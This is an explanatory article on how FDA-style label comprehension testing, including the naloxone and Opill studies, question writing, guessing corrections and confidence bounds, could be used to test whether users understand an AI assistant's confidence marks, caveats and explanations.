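# Testing whether people understand what AI systems say about their confidence, limits and reasons

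## What is being measured, and how drug labels came to be tested

Answers from AI systems such as chatbots often come with statements about how likely the answer is to be right, what the system cannot do, or why it answered as it did. A comprehension test checks whether ordinary people understand such a statement as its designers intended. Makers of non-prescription medicines in the United States have tested drug labels this way for decades, overseen by the federal drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

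Suppose a chatbot feature, the medicines assistant, answers questions about drugs sold without a prescription. Someone asks it whether ibuprofen is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets, and the answer is marked "85% confident". One reader takes the number as the chance that the answer is correct, so about one in seven answers at this level would be wrong. Another reader thinks 85% of the answer's content is accurate, so they expect a mistake somewhere in the details but see little reason to check the main advice. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed eight American chatbot users mock-ups of a conversation about a drug's side effects, some with confidence marks of 85% and 30%. They heard both interpretations, and several people changed theirs during a single interview.

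### Understanding, trust, reliance and liking

The two readers might well both say they found the number helpful, so asking them that would not reveal their disagreement. Many studies of AI systems ask questions like this, and the answers are easily mistaken for evidence of comprehension.

According to the FDA's guidance to industry, *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), a label comprehension study assesses both how well consumers understand the information on a drug label and how well they can apply it to a decision in a hypothetical situation. For an AI answer marked "85% confident", repeating the phrase shows very little understanding. Being able to say roughly how many of a hundred answers with that mark would be wrong shows much more, and testers can set the correct reply in advance.

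Trust is an attitude, a readiness to accept the system's output, so a question about it has no correct answer. In an experiment with 5,151 American adults, Warren and colleagues asked "How much would you trust the responses from this AI chatbot?" on a five-point scale. They also asked how accurate the response seemed, whether the chatbot gave enough information to judge it, what participants' overall impression was, and how likely they were to use or recommend the product. None of the six questions was about what the confidence mark meant. Confidence marks and source labels shifted people's first impressions slightly, but the effect disappeared once participants learned whether the response was right. The study measured attitudes, so we don't know how many participants would have read "85%" as a probability.

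Reliance is acting on an AI answer, and it is appropriate when people follow right answers and reject wrong ones. Because reliance is behaviour, questionnaires measure it only indirectly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared three groups, who saw explanations of an AI system's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, or no explanation. Their average confidence in their own decisions, rated from 1 to 7, was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively. Their average self-described reliance, on a scale from 10 to 50, was 33.4, 33.9 and 32.0. Neither measure differed reliably between the groups. A participant could sincerely report low reliance and still have accepted nearly every piece of advice.

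Some studies measure these things separately. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants watched recorded turns from a puzzle that two partners solved together. For each response, they judged how likely it was to be correct and how confident it appeared, then said what they would do next. The last question measures only intention, but the researchers did not have to infer that intention from a trust score.

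Liking a system, or feeling well informed by it, is even further from comprehension. In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, Warren and colleagues found that 95.4% were at least somewhat confident in their ability to evaluate the accuracy of chatbot responses. The survey did not test that ability. One of their interviewees took a low-confidence mark as a sign that the company was being open, so a warning that an answer may be wrong can improve a user's opinion of the product. The same person could understand that "30% confident" means the answer is probably wrong, like the medicines assistant for including the warning, trust it more in general, and still follow the answer because the pharmacy is shut.

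### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Because it is a property of the system, measuring it requires checking the system's answers rather than testing readers.

Say the medicines assistant gives 200 answers and marks 100 of them as "90% confident" and the other 100 as "60% confident". If it is well calibrated, about 90 of the first group and 60 of the second will be right. If pharmacists check the answers and find 78 and 56 right, the assistant is overconfident by 12 percentage points in the first group and 4 in the second. The average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group, is 8 points. Researchers call this average the expected calibration error.

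An assistant that is right three times in four and marks every answer "75% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which answers to check. To be useful in this way, confidence must tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This is called discrimination, and it needs its own measure. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports both calibration and discrimination for GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 554 moves in the puzzle. The probabilities the model assigned to its moves were too high. Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides the model's raw scores by one fitted constant before turning them into probabilities, brought them closer to the model's actual accuracy.

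### Why US law calls for tests of labels

A shopper can buy a non-prescription drug without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. In a briefing on Opill, a daily contraceptive pill whose maker had applied to sell it without a prescription, the FDA (2023) wrote, "In the nonprescription environment there is no gatekeeper." The packaging therefore has to include whatever a professional would have told the buyer.

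The FDA's authority to require comprehension studies comes from several provisions of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, none of which mentions such studies by name. Section 503(b)(1) calls for an assessment of whether a drug is safe to use without the supervision of a licensed practitioner. Section 505(d) requires adequate tests, by all methods reasonably applicable, to show that the drug is safe under the conditions in its proposed labelling. Under section 502, a drug is misbranded if it lacks adequate directions for use, or if the required wording is not "likely to be read and understood by the ordinary individual". Together, these provisions make comprehension part of the safety case, because a drug that is safe only when people follow the directions is not safe to sell for unsupervised use if buyers cannot understand them.

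Section 330.10 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which sets the standard for non-prescription labelling, goes further than the statute. It expressly includes "individuals of low comprehension" in its definition of the ordinary individual. This is the legal basis for recruiting weak readers for label studies. It also means that a good average result among confident readers is not enough to show that a label meets the standard.

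Both texts set the standard under "customary conditions of purchase and use", which for most drugs means in a shop or at home. The usual test conditions are easier, because the FDA recommends a comfortable, well-lit setting and lets participants consult the label as they answer. Catlin and Brass (2018), in *The Effectiveness of Nonprescription Drug Labels in the United States*, therefore suggest treating the results as idealised estimates. The statutory phrase is "read and understood", but a label comprehension study mainly tests understanding. Catlin and Brass cite one study in which only 48% of people said that they always read the instructions on non-prescription pain relievers before use.

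The FDA began with the layout of labels. It called a public hearing for 29 September 1995 on improving the format, and invited people with skills in design and consumer communication as well as manufacturers (FDA, 1995). This led to the standard "Drug Facts" panel, which the agency adopted by rule (Federal Register, 1999). The agency reasoned that shoppers would find warnings more easily and compare products quickly if every package had the same headings in the same places. According to Catlin and Brass, early FDA tests found the new panel more readable than the older labels, but nobody tested comprehensively to find the best format. A uniform layout also could not establish that buyers would understand a particular warning on a particular drug.

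Meanwhile, companies that wanted to move drugs from prescription to over-the-counter sale were submitting their own consumer studies, and the FDA needed a consistent way to judge them. A notice in the Federal Register (2006) announced that the Nonprescription Drugs Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, would discuss how to analyse and interpret such studies. The committee met on 25 September 2006. Before the meeting, The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Panel Meeting Menu Includes Self-Selection Risk/Benefit Evaluation* reported that one agenda item was how to weigh the harm to people who wrongly choose a drug against the benefit to those who choose it correctly.

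The FDA included the committee's advice in a draft guidance in May 2009 and in the final version in August 2010. In the draft, the FDA wrote that it "often requires" companies to run label comprehension studies, but in the final version it changed "often" to "sometimes". The guidance is not binding, and a company may propose another approach that satisfies the law. Still, in 2023 the FDA wrote that companies conduct these studies for virtually every new switch from prescription to non-prescription sale.

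### Three kinds of study

In a label comprehension study, participants read the proposed label at their own pace and then, with the label still in front of them, answer questions about invented people and situations. The study can show whether the wording conveys its main messages but, as the FDA says on the first page of its guidance, it cannot predict what people will do with the drug.

In a self-selection study, researchers ask people whether they themselves could use a drug, then compare their answers with their medical histories. This can show whether people for whom the drug is dangerous recognise that the warning applies to them. The FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) suggests opening with "Is it okay for you to use this medication?" In an actual use study, participants take the product home and researchers record what they do with it. This comes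 closest to ordinary behaviour, although diaries and calls from study nurses can act as reminders that real customers would not get.

Opill went through all three. In one label comprehension study, 477 participants answered questions about the Drug Facts panel. Another 206 women with a history of breast cancer, who should not take the drug, decided whether it was suitable for them. In the actual use study, 883 people used the pill at home for up to 24 weeks. The evidence still depended partly on participants' own accounts, and FDA reviewers found that a substantial portion of them had overstated how many tablets they took.

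The FDA recommends getting the label right in a comprehension study before testing self-selection or use, because people who misunderstand a label are unlikely to choose or use the drug correctly. Good comprehension is much weaker evidence that they will. Catlin and Brass describe the case of lovastatin, a cholesterol drug that its maker proposed to sell without a prescription. In a label comprehension study, more than 90% of participants correctly answered questions about what the drug treats, how much to take and how often. In an actual use study, 209 people believed they could start taking it at once, but FDA reviewers judged that only 3 of them were right on every criterion on the label. This was a demanding test because the criteria included age, other medicines, risk factors and cholesterol level. Some people may also have understood the cholesterol limit but not known their own level.

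### From medicine labels to AI systems

Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug is in much the same position as the shopper in the aisle, with a text to interpret and no professional at hand. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's own count. The true number of people may be lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once (Radar Digital, *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, 2026). In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 79% of respondents rated it important to know when a chatbot is unsure about health or medical advice, but asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among their least common ways of checking an answer. Most users will therefore see only the confidence statements that a system displays unprompted,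 which is a reason to test those statements before release.

The comparison has weak points. Every buyer of a drug reads the same printed words, whereas an AI system generates each answer anew, often including the caveats. A drug is sold for stated uses, so its maker can work out what buyers must understand, but a general-purpose assistant has no single approved use. The confidence that an AI system states may also be wrong, in which case it misleads the users who understand it.

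## Choosing the messages and writing the questions

A comprehension test starts with a list of what readers must understand. The FDA calls each item a communication objective and recommends that drug makers write the list before the study begins. An objective is primary if misunderstanding it could do serious harm. Each primary objective needs a pass mark, a minimum comprehension rate that should reflect the clinical stakes. Secondary objectives, such as advice to maintain a healthy diet while taking the drug, need no pass mark, and makers can leave other messages untested. Writing the list early also prevents a company from downgrading a message after learning that people misunderstood it.

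### Ranking messages by harm

In 2018, contractors tested a label that the FDA had written for naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses. According to *Comprehension for OTC Naloxone (CONFER) Pivotal Label Comprehension Study*, FDA staff asked addiction specialists and the agency's own experts what a bystander has to do in an emergency, then cut the label down to little more than that. They chose eight primary objectives, the most important of which was calling 911, with a pass mark of 90%. The pass mark was 85% for each of the other steps, such as giving the first dose, and 80% for recognising an overdose and for knowing what the product treats. The warning that the person may wake up shaking, sweating or angry was a secondary message. Missing it is less likely to lead to a death than not calling 911.

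The makers of Opill also sorted their messages by clinical risk. In *Label comprehension study for a proposed over-the-counter progestin-only pill*, Grindlay, Bradford and colleagues (2025) report 14 primary messages, all with the same 90% pass mark, and 19 secondary messages.

Asking the public what they want to know produces a different list. In *Building Trust* (2026), 159 people in Michigan each had 21 points to divide among ten kinds of information that a label for a health AI tool might carry. Privacy came first with 500 points, and whether the tool meets safety and effectiveness standards came third with 432. Many participants assumed that someone would have checked safety before a clinic used the tool. Such a vote is a good guide to what people want on a label, but it doesn't reliably show which misunderstandings would injure them. For that, designers need people who know how injuries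 happen, such as pharmacists.

Designers can rank the messages on an AI system's screen by the worst likely outcome of misunderstanding each one. Misreading a confidence mark does far more harm when the question is about blood thinners than when it is about cough sweets, so the ranking has to assume the most dangerous question the system is meant to answer. That question is easier to identify for a feature restricted to one subject than for a general-purpose chatbot, where it could be almost anything.

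### The medicines assistant

The medicines assistant is an invented feature of this restricted kind. It gives short answers, each with the confidence mark beside it and a caveat below. The caveat is that the assistant has only the information the user has typed, and that its answers leave out safety warnings issued after 1 June. Each answer also has a panel headed "Why this answer", which lists the source and the facts behind the advice.

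On the screen used for the test, a man named Sam has asked whether he can take ibuprofen with his blood-pressure tablets. The answer advises him to choose a different painkiller, and the panel cites the ibuprofen leaflet and the tablets. The designers might settle on these six objectives for the feature:

| Communication objective | Rank | Harm if a reader misunderstands | Answer that counts as correct |
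|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence: about 15 in 100 answers with an 85% mark give wrong advice | Primary | Treats "safe to combine" as certain and takes a dangerous combination | About 15 of 100 such answers give wrong advice |
| Confidence: the mark applies to the main advice, not to the share of details that are right | Primary | Checks the details but not the advice | The main advice itself may be wrong |
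| Caveat: the assistant knows only what the user types | Primary | Has kidney disease, does not mention it, and thinks the answer allows for it | The answer does not allow for the kidney disease |
| Caveat: answers leave out warnings issued after 1 June | Primary | Takes a product that its maker recalled in July | The answer would not reflect the July recall |
| Explanation: the reasons apply to this answer and do not show what would be safe if the facts changed | Primary | Stops taking blood-pressure tablets in order to take ibuprofen | The explanation does not show whether that would be safe |
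| Explanation: the answer draws on the ibuprofen leaflet | Secondary | Loses time looking in the wrong place | The ibuprofen leaflet |

The fifth objective concerns out-of-scope inferences, which are conclusions that the explanation does not support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a credit decision. The participants generally interpreted what an explanation showed correctly. When they wanted information it did not contain, they often invented a plausible answer without noticing that the information was missing. Some questions therefore need to offer "It doesn't say" as the correct answer, or the test will miss this mistake.

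### Settling what a message means

The last column of the table depends on decisions that only the designers can make. Warren and colleagues heard people interpret "85% confident" in two ways, as the chance that the answer is right or as the share of it that is accurate. Both readings are reasonable, so until the designers choose one, a tester who hears "a few of the details are probably off" has no basis for marking that response wrong.

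If the mark gives the chance that the main advice is right, the team must also decide what makes advice right, who judges it, and which answers the percentage covers. For the medicines assistant, the designers might have two pharmacists review a sample of answers at each confidence level, and count advice as wrong if either would have told the customer something materially different. They can then check the assistant's calibration and correct the marks before anyone tests comprehension, so that participants don't get full credit for correctly understanding marks that are wrong.

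Vague caveats have the same problem. After reading "Check important information", one person might check only doses and another might check every answer, and neither is wrong unless the designers have defined what is important. If the team can't agree on what to put in the "correct answer" column, the message is not ready for users.

### Writing the questions

The FDA's rules for questions come from its 2010 guidance. Some details may change, because Congress has required the agency to publish new guidance by May 2027 on switching drugs from prescription to non-prescription sale, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

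Participants can see the label throughout. The FDA advises telling them beforehand that they can look back at it, but not urging them to do so at every question. Concentrics Research, one of the firms that ran the naloxone study, wrote a pilot version of the interview, the *Label Comprehension Study Adult Questionnaire*. Interviewers told participants that "this is not a memory test" and that the questions were about what they had read, not what they already knew. For the medicines assistant, the equivalent is to show a frozen copy of Sam's screen beside every question.

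Many of the questions describe an invented person. In one item from the pilot, Mindy has a friend who has overdosed on heroin and won't wake up, and the interviewer asks, "What, if anything, does the label say Mindy should do now?" The scenario gives everyone the same facts, so one answer is correct for everybody, which wouldn't be true of questions about participants' own health. The FDA also warns that making people think about their medical history can bias their later answers. Scenarios also make people apply the label. In one example from the guidance, participants are given the age and weight of a woman's son and have to work out how many teaspoons he should have, which they can't do just by copying out the dosing table.

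Mindy's question is about what the label means. "What would you do?" is a question about intended behaviour, which the FDA excludes from label comprehension studies and leaves to actual use studies. A participant may describe good intentions, or may understand the instruction perfectly and say that they would ignore it. In practice, the two kinds of question sometimes overlap. The FDA's naloxone interviews began by asking participants to imagine using the product on a friend and talk through what they would do, "based on the label". The designers wanted to hear the emergency steps in a natural order, and the words "based on the label" kept the exercise tied to the text.

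A leading question gives away its answer. The FDA gives the example of asking whether it was okay or not okay for a man to stop taking the drug and see his doctor because of a rash. Most people will approve of someone who has already been careful. It is better to say that the man developed a rash after he started taking the drug and ask what he should do. An earlier question can also give away the answer to a later one. For the medicines assistant, a question that mentions the July recall should come after any open question about what the assistant's answer leaves out. In the naloxone study, interviewers asked the questions in a different order from the information on the label, and participants could not go back and change an answer.

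The FDA recommends against multiple-choice questions when the right answer is "talk to a doctor", since people who don't understand the label may choose that answer because it sounds responsible. This rules out multiple choice for many of the questions one might ask about AI caveats, which often advise users to consult a professional. Open questions are safer but still imperfect, because someone who has never read the caveat can answer "ask a pharmacist" from common sense.

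The FDA wants makers to word the questions simply and try them on a small group first. When an answer is wrong, the interviewer should ask why and write down the reply verbatim, because it often shows which phrase needs changing.

### Guessing

A test of a drug label might ask, "Sally is pregnant and would like to take the drug. Is that okay or not okay?" Someone who doesn't understand the label has a 50% chance of guessing the right answer. The FDA therefore recommends following such closed questions with an open one, such as "Why did you say that?" It also recommends an "I don't know" option for multiple-choice questions, so that people feel free to admit it.

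The effect of guessing is easy to calculate. Let k be the share of participants who know the answer, and g the chance that someone who does not know it picks it anyway. The share who answer correctly, p, consists of those who know and those who guess well:

p = k + (1 − k)g

Solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

On a yes/no item, the chance of guessing correctly, g, is 0.5. If 90% of participants answer correctly, the share who knew the answer, k, is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.8. Out of 100 people, 80 knew the answer and 20 guessed, 10 of them correctly. If 90% knew the answer, 95% would answer correctly. With four options that guessers are equally likely to choose, a score of 90% means that about 87% knew the answer.

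The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, but in a test about medicines they may not. Suppose that 80% of them say "not okay" because it seems safer. On a question where "not okay" is right, g is then 0.8, and a score of 90% means that only half the participants knew the answer. Testers can reduce this problem by including scenarios in which the correct answer is "okay". An "I don't know" option lowers g instead. If everyone who is unsure chooses it, nobody guesses and the uncorrected score is accurate. If fewer people are right than guessing would produce, k is negative. A negative k is useless as an estimate, but it suggests that the wording is pushing people towards the wrong answer.

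The correction estimates how many people guessed, but not which ones. Asking each person "Why did you say that?" can identify them if the scorers have decided in advance which reasons count.

### Two questionnaire items rewritten

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 340 American patients saw short labels for a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The patients rated their agreement with statements including "I would seek a second opinion," which the researchers reasonably used to measure trust. It would not work as a test of comprehension, because it asks about intended behaviour, has no correct answer, and sounds sensible to agree with. About 63% of the ratings were in agreement, and these could have come from people who distrusted the app, people who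 are cautious about everything, or people who had read the instruction to talk to a doctor after an alert.

A comprehension item could read: "Rosa wears this watch, and it has just sent her an alert. According to the label, what does the alert mean? Why did you say that?" The label describes the app as identifying a potential episode of atrial fibrillation, so the correct answer is that Rosa may be having one. Someone who thinks the alert is a definite diagnosis has misunderstood. Asking what the alert means works better here than asking what Rosa should do, because almost anyone would send her to a doctor, whether or not they understood the label.

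The second item comes from *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a study of explanations for claims that a chatbot makes about data. Participants answered "How well do you understand the steps the AI agent took" on a seven-point scale. The item covers all the steps at once, although the FDA wants each question to address a single point, and researchers can't check the answer because participants rate their own understanding. A version for the medicines assistant might be: "Sam has asthma. He typed only the question shown on the screen. According to the screen, did the assistant take his asthma into account?" Participants choose yes, no or "I don't know", then answer "Why did you say that?" The correct answer is no, because the assistant received only what Sam typed. The follow-up question helps identify participants who choose no for the wrong reason,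 such as "computers never get these things right".

### Why self-ratings cannot replace a test

Asking people whether they understood is quicker than any of this, and researchers still do it. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants rated their own understanding of charts about AI systems, and most gave higher ratings when an AI-written explanation came with the chart. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026), twelve people answered the question "Does this explanation make sense?" about two examples. For each example, nine said yes without having to reread the explanation. In the smartwatch study by Zhu and colleagues, participants agreed in 84% of ratings that the label was easy to understand. The pilot came closer to a comprehension test than the main survey did, because the interviewer asked four people to explain the label in their own words.

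*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected both self-ratings and test scores. The researchers showed 200 university graduates line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Colouring on each graph highlighted the part of the line that had supposedly determined the AI's decision. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision on 20 more, where guessing would score 50%. One group saw accurate highlighting. For the other three, the highlighted area overlapped with the true one by 85%, 70% or 55%.

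In the 70% and 55% groups, average scores were 54.4% and 52.5%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The correction for guessing implies that these participants knew the answer on about 9% and 5% of the graphs. Yet 40% and 37% of them agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The corrected scores are shares of predictions and the self-ratings are shares of people, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Across all four groups, average correlations between self-ratings and scores were no higher than 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match.

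Self-ratings were most informative in the group with accurate highlighting, where the correlations rose to between 0.28 and 0.43. But this was mainly true of participants who predicted well. Among those who scored below 80%, the correlations were close to zero. Testers don't yet know whether their message works, so they can't assume that participants will predict well enough for self-ratings to be informative.

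Good predictions did not guarantee a correct idea of how the AI worked. In the accurate group, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right. When asked what pattern the AI used, 12 of them named it, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. Some of the other 11 may have struggled to put a shape into words, which is a reason to be patient with muddled replies to "Why did you say that?"

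Self-ratings can also fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people chose the best age for invented individuals and couples to claim Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice case, one group read a usable reason, for example that a person with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments. A second group read only that the recommended age was best, and a third read no explanation. In a later test without help, the average error was 2.5 years in the first group, 3.1 in the second and 2.9 in the third. The first group did reliably better than the second, which did no better than the third. Yet the first two groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. Their ratings of how much the explanations had helped did not differ reliably either, although the researchers could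 not show that these ratings were equal.

People can also underrate a helpful explanation. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 288 people decided on loan applications with various kinds of AI help. They found counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the AI's decision, less understandable than other kinds, but made more accurate decisions with them. Some of the improvement came from following the AI more often when it was right, so it is not direct evidence that people understood the explanations. Still, a designer who chose the explanation people found clearest would have rejected one that helped them.

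### Interviewers and online forms

Someone can understand a label and still fail the test because they could not read the question. For that reason, interviewers in the naloxone pilot by Concentrics Research read each question aloud while the participant followed it on a card. They did not read out their list of correct and incorrect answers, so that participants had to answer in their own words. They could also ask for more detail. In the first item, "Why do you say that?" is followed by "Can you tell me more about that?"

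An interviewer can undermine the test by helping participants, even with a nod or a friendly rephrasing, so the FDA recommends training interviewers and scripting their replies. In the pilot, interviewers told participants who asked for help that they could offer nothing beyond the script, and said, "I am testing the label and I am not testing you."

An online form shows everyone the same words, and no interviewer is present to influence the answers by nodding. It also resembles how people would use the medicines assistant, alone with a screen. But participants have to read the questions and type their reasons. Written questions can still be open-ended. In *Testing of Candidate Icons to Identify Acetaminophen-Containing Medicines*, participants wrote down what they thought each symbol meant. Short replies are hard to judge, however. Baer and colleagues point out that a brief mention of "peaks"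 could count as correct in their online study without showing that the person had understood the rule. They also could not rule out careless answers, and no form can stop a participant from pasting the question into a chatbot.

Video calls allow live interviews without requiring everyone to travel, and Grindlay and colleagues used them for Opill. For the medicines assistant, online forms would be adequate for comparing early wordings, with live interviews for the primary objectives in the final test. Everyone in that test should answer in the same way, because if weak readers talked to an interviewer while the others filled in a form, any difference between the groups might be due to the method and not the screen.

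## Scoring the answers and setting the pass mark

After interviewing hundreds of people, the testers have to decide which answers show understanding and whether enough people gave them. The FDA published the scoring rules and full results of the naloxone study, known as CONFER, so readers can see how much depends on these decisions. The results include two messages that missed their pass marks.

Between May and August 2018, two research firms interviewed 710 people. Of these, 430 used opioids or knew someone who did, 140 were aged 15 to 17, and 140 were adults from the general public. Each participant read a one-page label for a nasal spray or an auto-injector, then talked through the emergency steps and answered questions about invented people.

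Scorers graded each response as correct, acceptable or incorrect. They judged three emergency steps (checking the person, giving a dose and calling 911) from the talk-through alone. For the other messages, they combined the answer to a question with the participant's reason for it, so a correct answer with an acceptable reason was graded acceptable overall. On two questions, a good talk-through could make up for a wrong answer. The scoring plan didn't cover a few combinations, such as a correct answer with a wrong reason, and the scorers decided how to grade these after they had seen the responses.

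The comprehension rate was the share of participants whose response was correct or acceptable. A message passed if the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval for that rate was at or above the pass mark.

| Message | Pass mark | Correct or acceptable | Lower bound | Strictly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for an overdose | 85% | 95.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
| Give the first dose | 85% | 98.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% |
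| Call 911 immediately | 90% | 90.3% | 87.9% | 85.1% |
| Check, give a dose and call 911 (combined) | 85% | 81.1% | 78.0% | 79.7% |
| Repeat the dose every 2–3 minutes if needed | 85% | 93.8% | 91.8% | 70.4% |
| Stay until help arrives | 85% | 91.1% | 88.8% | 73.8% |
| The product treats opioid overdose | 80% | 96.5% | 94.9% | 60.1% |
| Signs of an overdose | 80% | 94.5% | 92.6% | 90.3% |

Six of the eight messages passed. "Call 911 immediately" failed even though 641 of the 710 participants (90.3%) understood it, because the lower bound of the confidence interval was only 87.9%. At least 655 participants had to understand it for it to pass. The combined measure, which required participants to get all three emergency steps right, missed its pass mark by more.

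### Why the FDA accepted the label

A separate team of FDA reviewers looked at the 69 people who had failed "call 911 immediately". In the talk-through, 25 of them never mentioned 911. The other 44 said they would call, but only conditionally, such as after waiting to see whether the dose worked. This is a real misunderstanding, because naloxone can wear off before the opioid does.

The reviewers found three responses that deserved a "correct" even under the study's strict coding rules, which raised the total to 644, still too few to pass. They also checked whether the 69 had mentioned 911 later in the interview. Twenty-two had, 17 in response to one question and 14 in response to another, with 9 counted in both. If all 22 had counted as correct, the total would have been 663 and the message would have passed. But the instruction on the label is to call immediately, and mentioning 911 at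 some point doesn't show that a person understood that.

The FDA had other reasons too. Among people who already knew of naloxone, and were therefore more likely to buy it, 92.5% got the message right, though even in that group the lower bound would have been slightly under 90%. The clinical reviewer suggested that fear of getting into trouble might deter some people from calling 911, which better wording would not fix. The reviewer also argued that a lower bound of 88% might be reasonable for a drug that can save a life, since giving naloxone without calling 911 is still much better than not giving it.

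The agency concluded that manufacturers could use the label. It recommended that they try to improve the 911 instruction, but allowed them to keep the tested wording if nothing worked better. *FDA initiative for drug facts label for over-the-counter naloxone* (Cohen, Mahoney and colleagues, 2020), the published account, called the label adequate and said the two failed messages "came close". That is fair for the 911 step, but the combined measure was seven points short. The FDA's reviewers gave the combined measure less weight because someone can understand all three steps and forget to say one aloud. They had some grounds for this. At most 112 people can have failed any of the separate steps, but 134 failed the combined measure, so it must have been scored more strictly. For example, some of the people who failed it described giving the dose before checking the person.

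Such near misses are not unusual. Oakes (2020) reports in *FDA labeling study helps clear path for OTC naloxone* that Cohen and colleagues wrote that the 911 result resembled those of many other label studies in which the FDA had approved the label after weighing the drug's overall benefits and risks. Comprehension scores are seldom much higher. Catlin and Brass report that in a study of the heartburn drug omeprazole, 95% of people understood that the dose was one tablet and 91% understood that they should take it for 14 days.

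A pass mark is therefore a target, and missing it does not automatically stop a product. FDA guidance tells companies to judge success by criteria fixed in advance, but the agency also wants them to consider what participants said. Checking transcripts for scoring errors fits that advice well. The argument that 88% is enough for a life-saving drug is harder to defend when it is made after the study, since everyone already knew that naloxone saves lives and the FDA could have set the mark at 88% beforehand. Still, fixing the mark in advance was useful because it made the shortfall visible and meant the agency had to give its reasons in public.

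### Strict and lenient scoring

The last column of the table counts only responses that scorers graded as fully correct. For the message about what the product treats, the rate falls from 96.5% to 60.1%, because 258 people gave responses that were acceptable but not fully correct. If the FDA had applied its pass marks to fully correct responses only, three of the eight messages would have passed: checking for an overdose, giving the first dose and recognising the signs.

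The strict figure isn't necessarily better. When interviewers asked what an opioid was, 22% of participants said heroin, another 22% said pain medicine without mentioning prescriptions, and 12% just said it was a drug. The clinical reviewer thought that most people knew enough to recognise a possible overdose and use naloxone, even if they couldn't define the word. But a vague answer can also hide a dangerous mistake, as "call for help at some point" would if the question was what to do immediately.

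In its *Procedures for the development and testing of public information symbols* (1989), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) allowed more lenient scoring for less important symbols. Three judges independently sorted people's interpretations of a symbol into seven categories, including "correct understanding is certain", "likely", "marginally likely", wrong, "don't know" and the opposite of the intended meaning. Normally only answers in the "certain" and "likely" categories counted towards the pass mark. If a less important symbol would otherwise fail, testers could also count the "marginally likely" answers, but they could not do this for safety symbols.

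The medicines assistant's designers can list correct, acceptable and incorrect answers before the first interview. If the message is that about 15 in 100 answers with an 85% mark give wrong advice, "about 15" is correct. They might accept anything from 10 to 20, which includes "one in seven". "Hardly any" is incorrect. "Some of them" is harder to score because it could mean 2 or 40. If the designers want users to check the advice before combining medicines, they should accept "some of them" only when the follow-up answer shows that the person sees a reason to check.

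Two people should then score each answer independently from transcripts. In the naloxone study, the contractors relied on what interviewers had written down, and the FDA found several places where the codes did not match the transcripts. A random check of 10% of participants had missed these errors, possibly because it covered simpler questions. The final report should give both the strict and the lenient rates so readers can see how much the result depends on the scoring.

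### The lower confidence bound

A test with 710 people gives only an estimate of how much of the wider population would understand the message, because another 710 might have done slightly better or worse. The FDA therefore recommends comparing the pass mark with the lower confidence bound rather than the observed rate.

The naloxone study used the Clopper–Pearson method, also called the exact method. It starts from a question: if the true comprehension rate were some value L, how likely would a result at least as good as the observed one be? When L is low, such a result would be a remarkable piece of luck. As L rises, it becomes more likely. The lower bound is the value of L at which the probability reaches 2.5%. For "call 911 immediately", it solves

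P(641 or more correct out of 710, if the true rate is L) = 0.025

and the solution is 87.9%. The upper bound, 92.4%, comes from the same calculation in the other direction, as the true rate at which a result of 641 or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%. The method is called exact because it uses the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of correct answers, instead of approximating it with a bell curve.

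Small samples give very wide confidence intervals. If all 20 people in a test understand a message, the lower bound L of the 95% interval is found by solving L^20 = 0.025, which gives only 83%. Even if everyone understands, it takes 36 people to reach a lower bound of 90%.

### How many people to test

Under this method, a study with a 90% pass mark has at most a 2.5% chance of passing if the true comprehension rate is exactly 90%. The true rate has to be above the mark for the study to have a good chance of passing, and the smaller the margin, the more participants the study needs. The FDA recommends enough participants to give the study an 80% to 90% chance of passing, known as its power, if the message is as clear as its designers expect.

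A standard formula gives the approximate number of people, n, from the pass mark p₀ and the expected true rate p₁:

n = [(1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 2.5% chance of passing a message that is only just at the mark, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%. Suppose the medicines assistant has a pass mark of 90% and its designers expect 94% of users to understand the caveat that it knows only what they type. The top of the fraction is 1.96 × 0.300 + 0.84 × 0.237, or about 0.788. Dividing by 0.04 and squaring gives 388, so they need about 390 people. With 390 participants and the exact method, the message passes if at least 363 of them, or 93.1%, understand it. If the designers are right about the 94%, the chance of this is about 81%.

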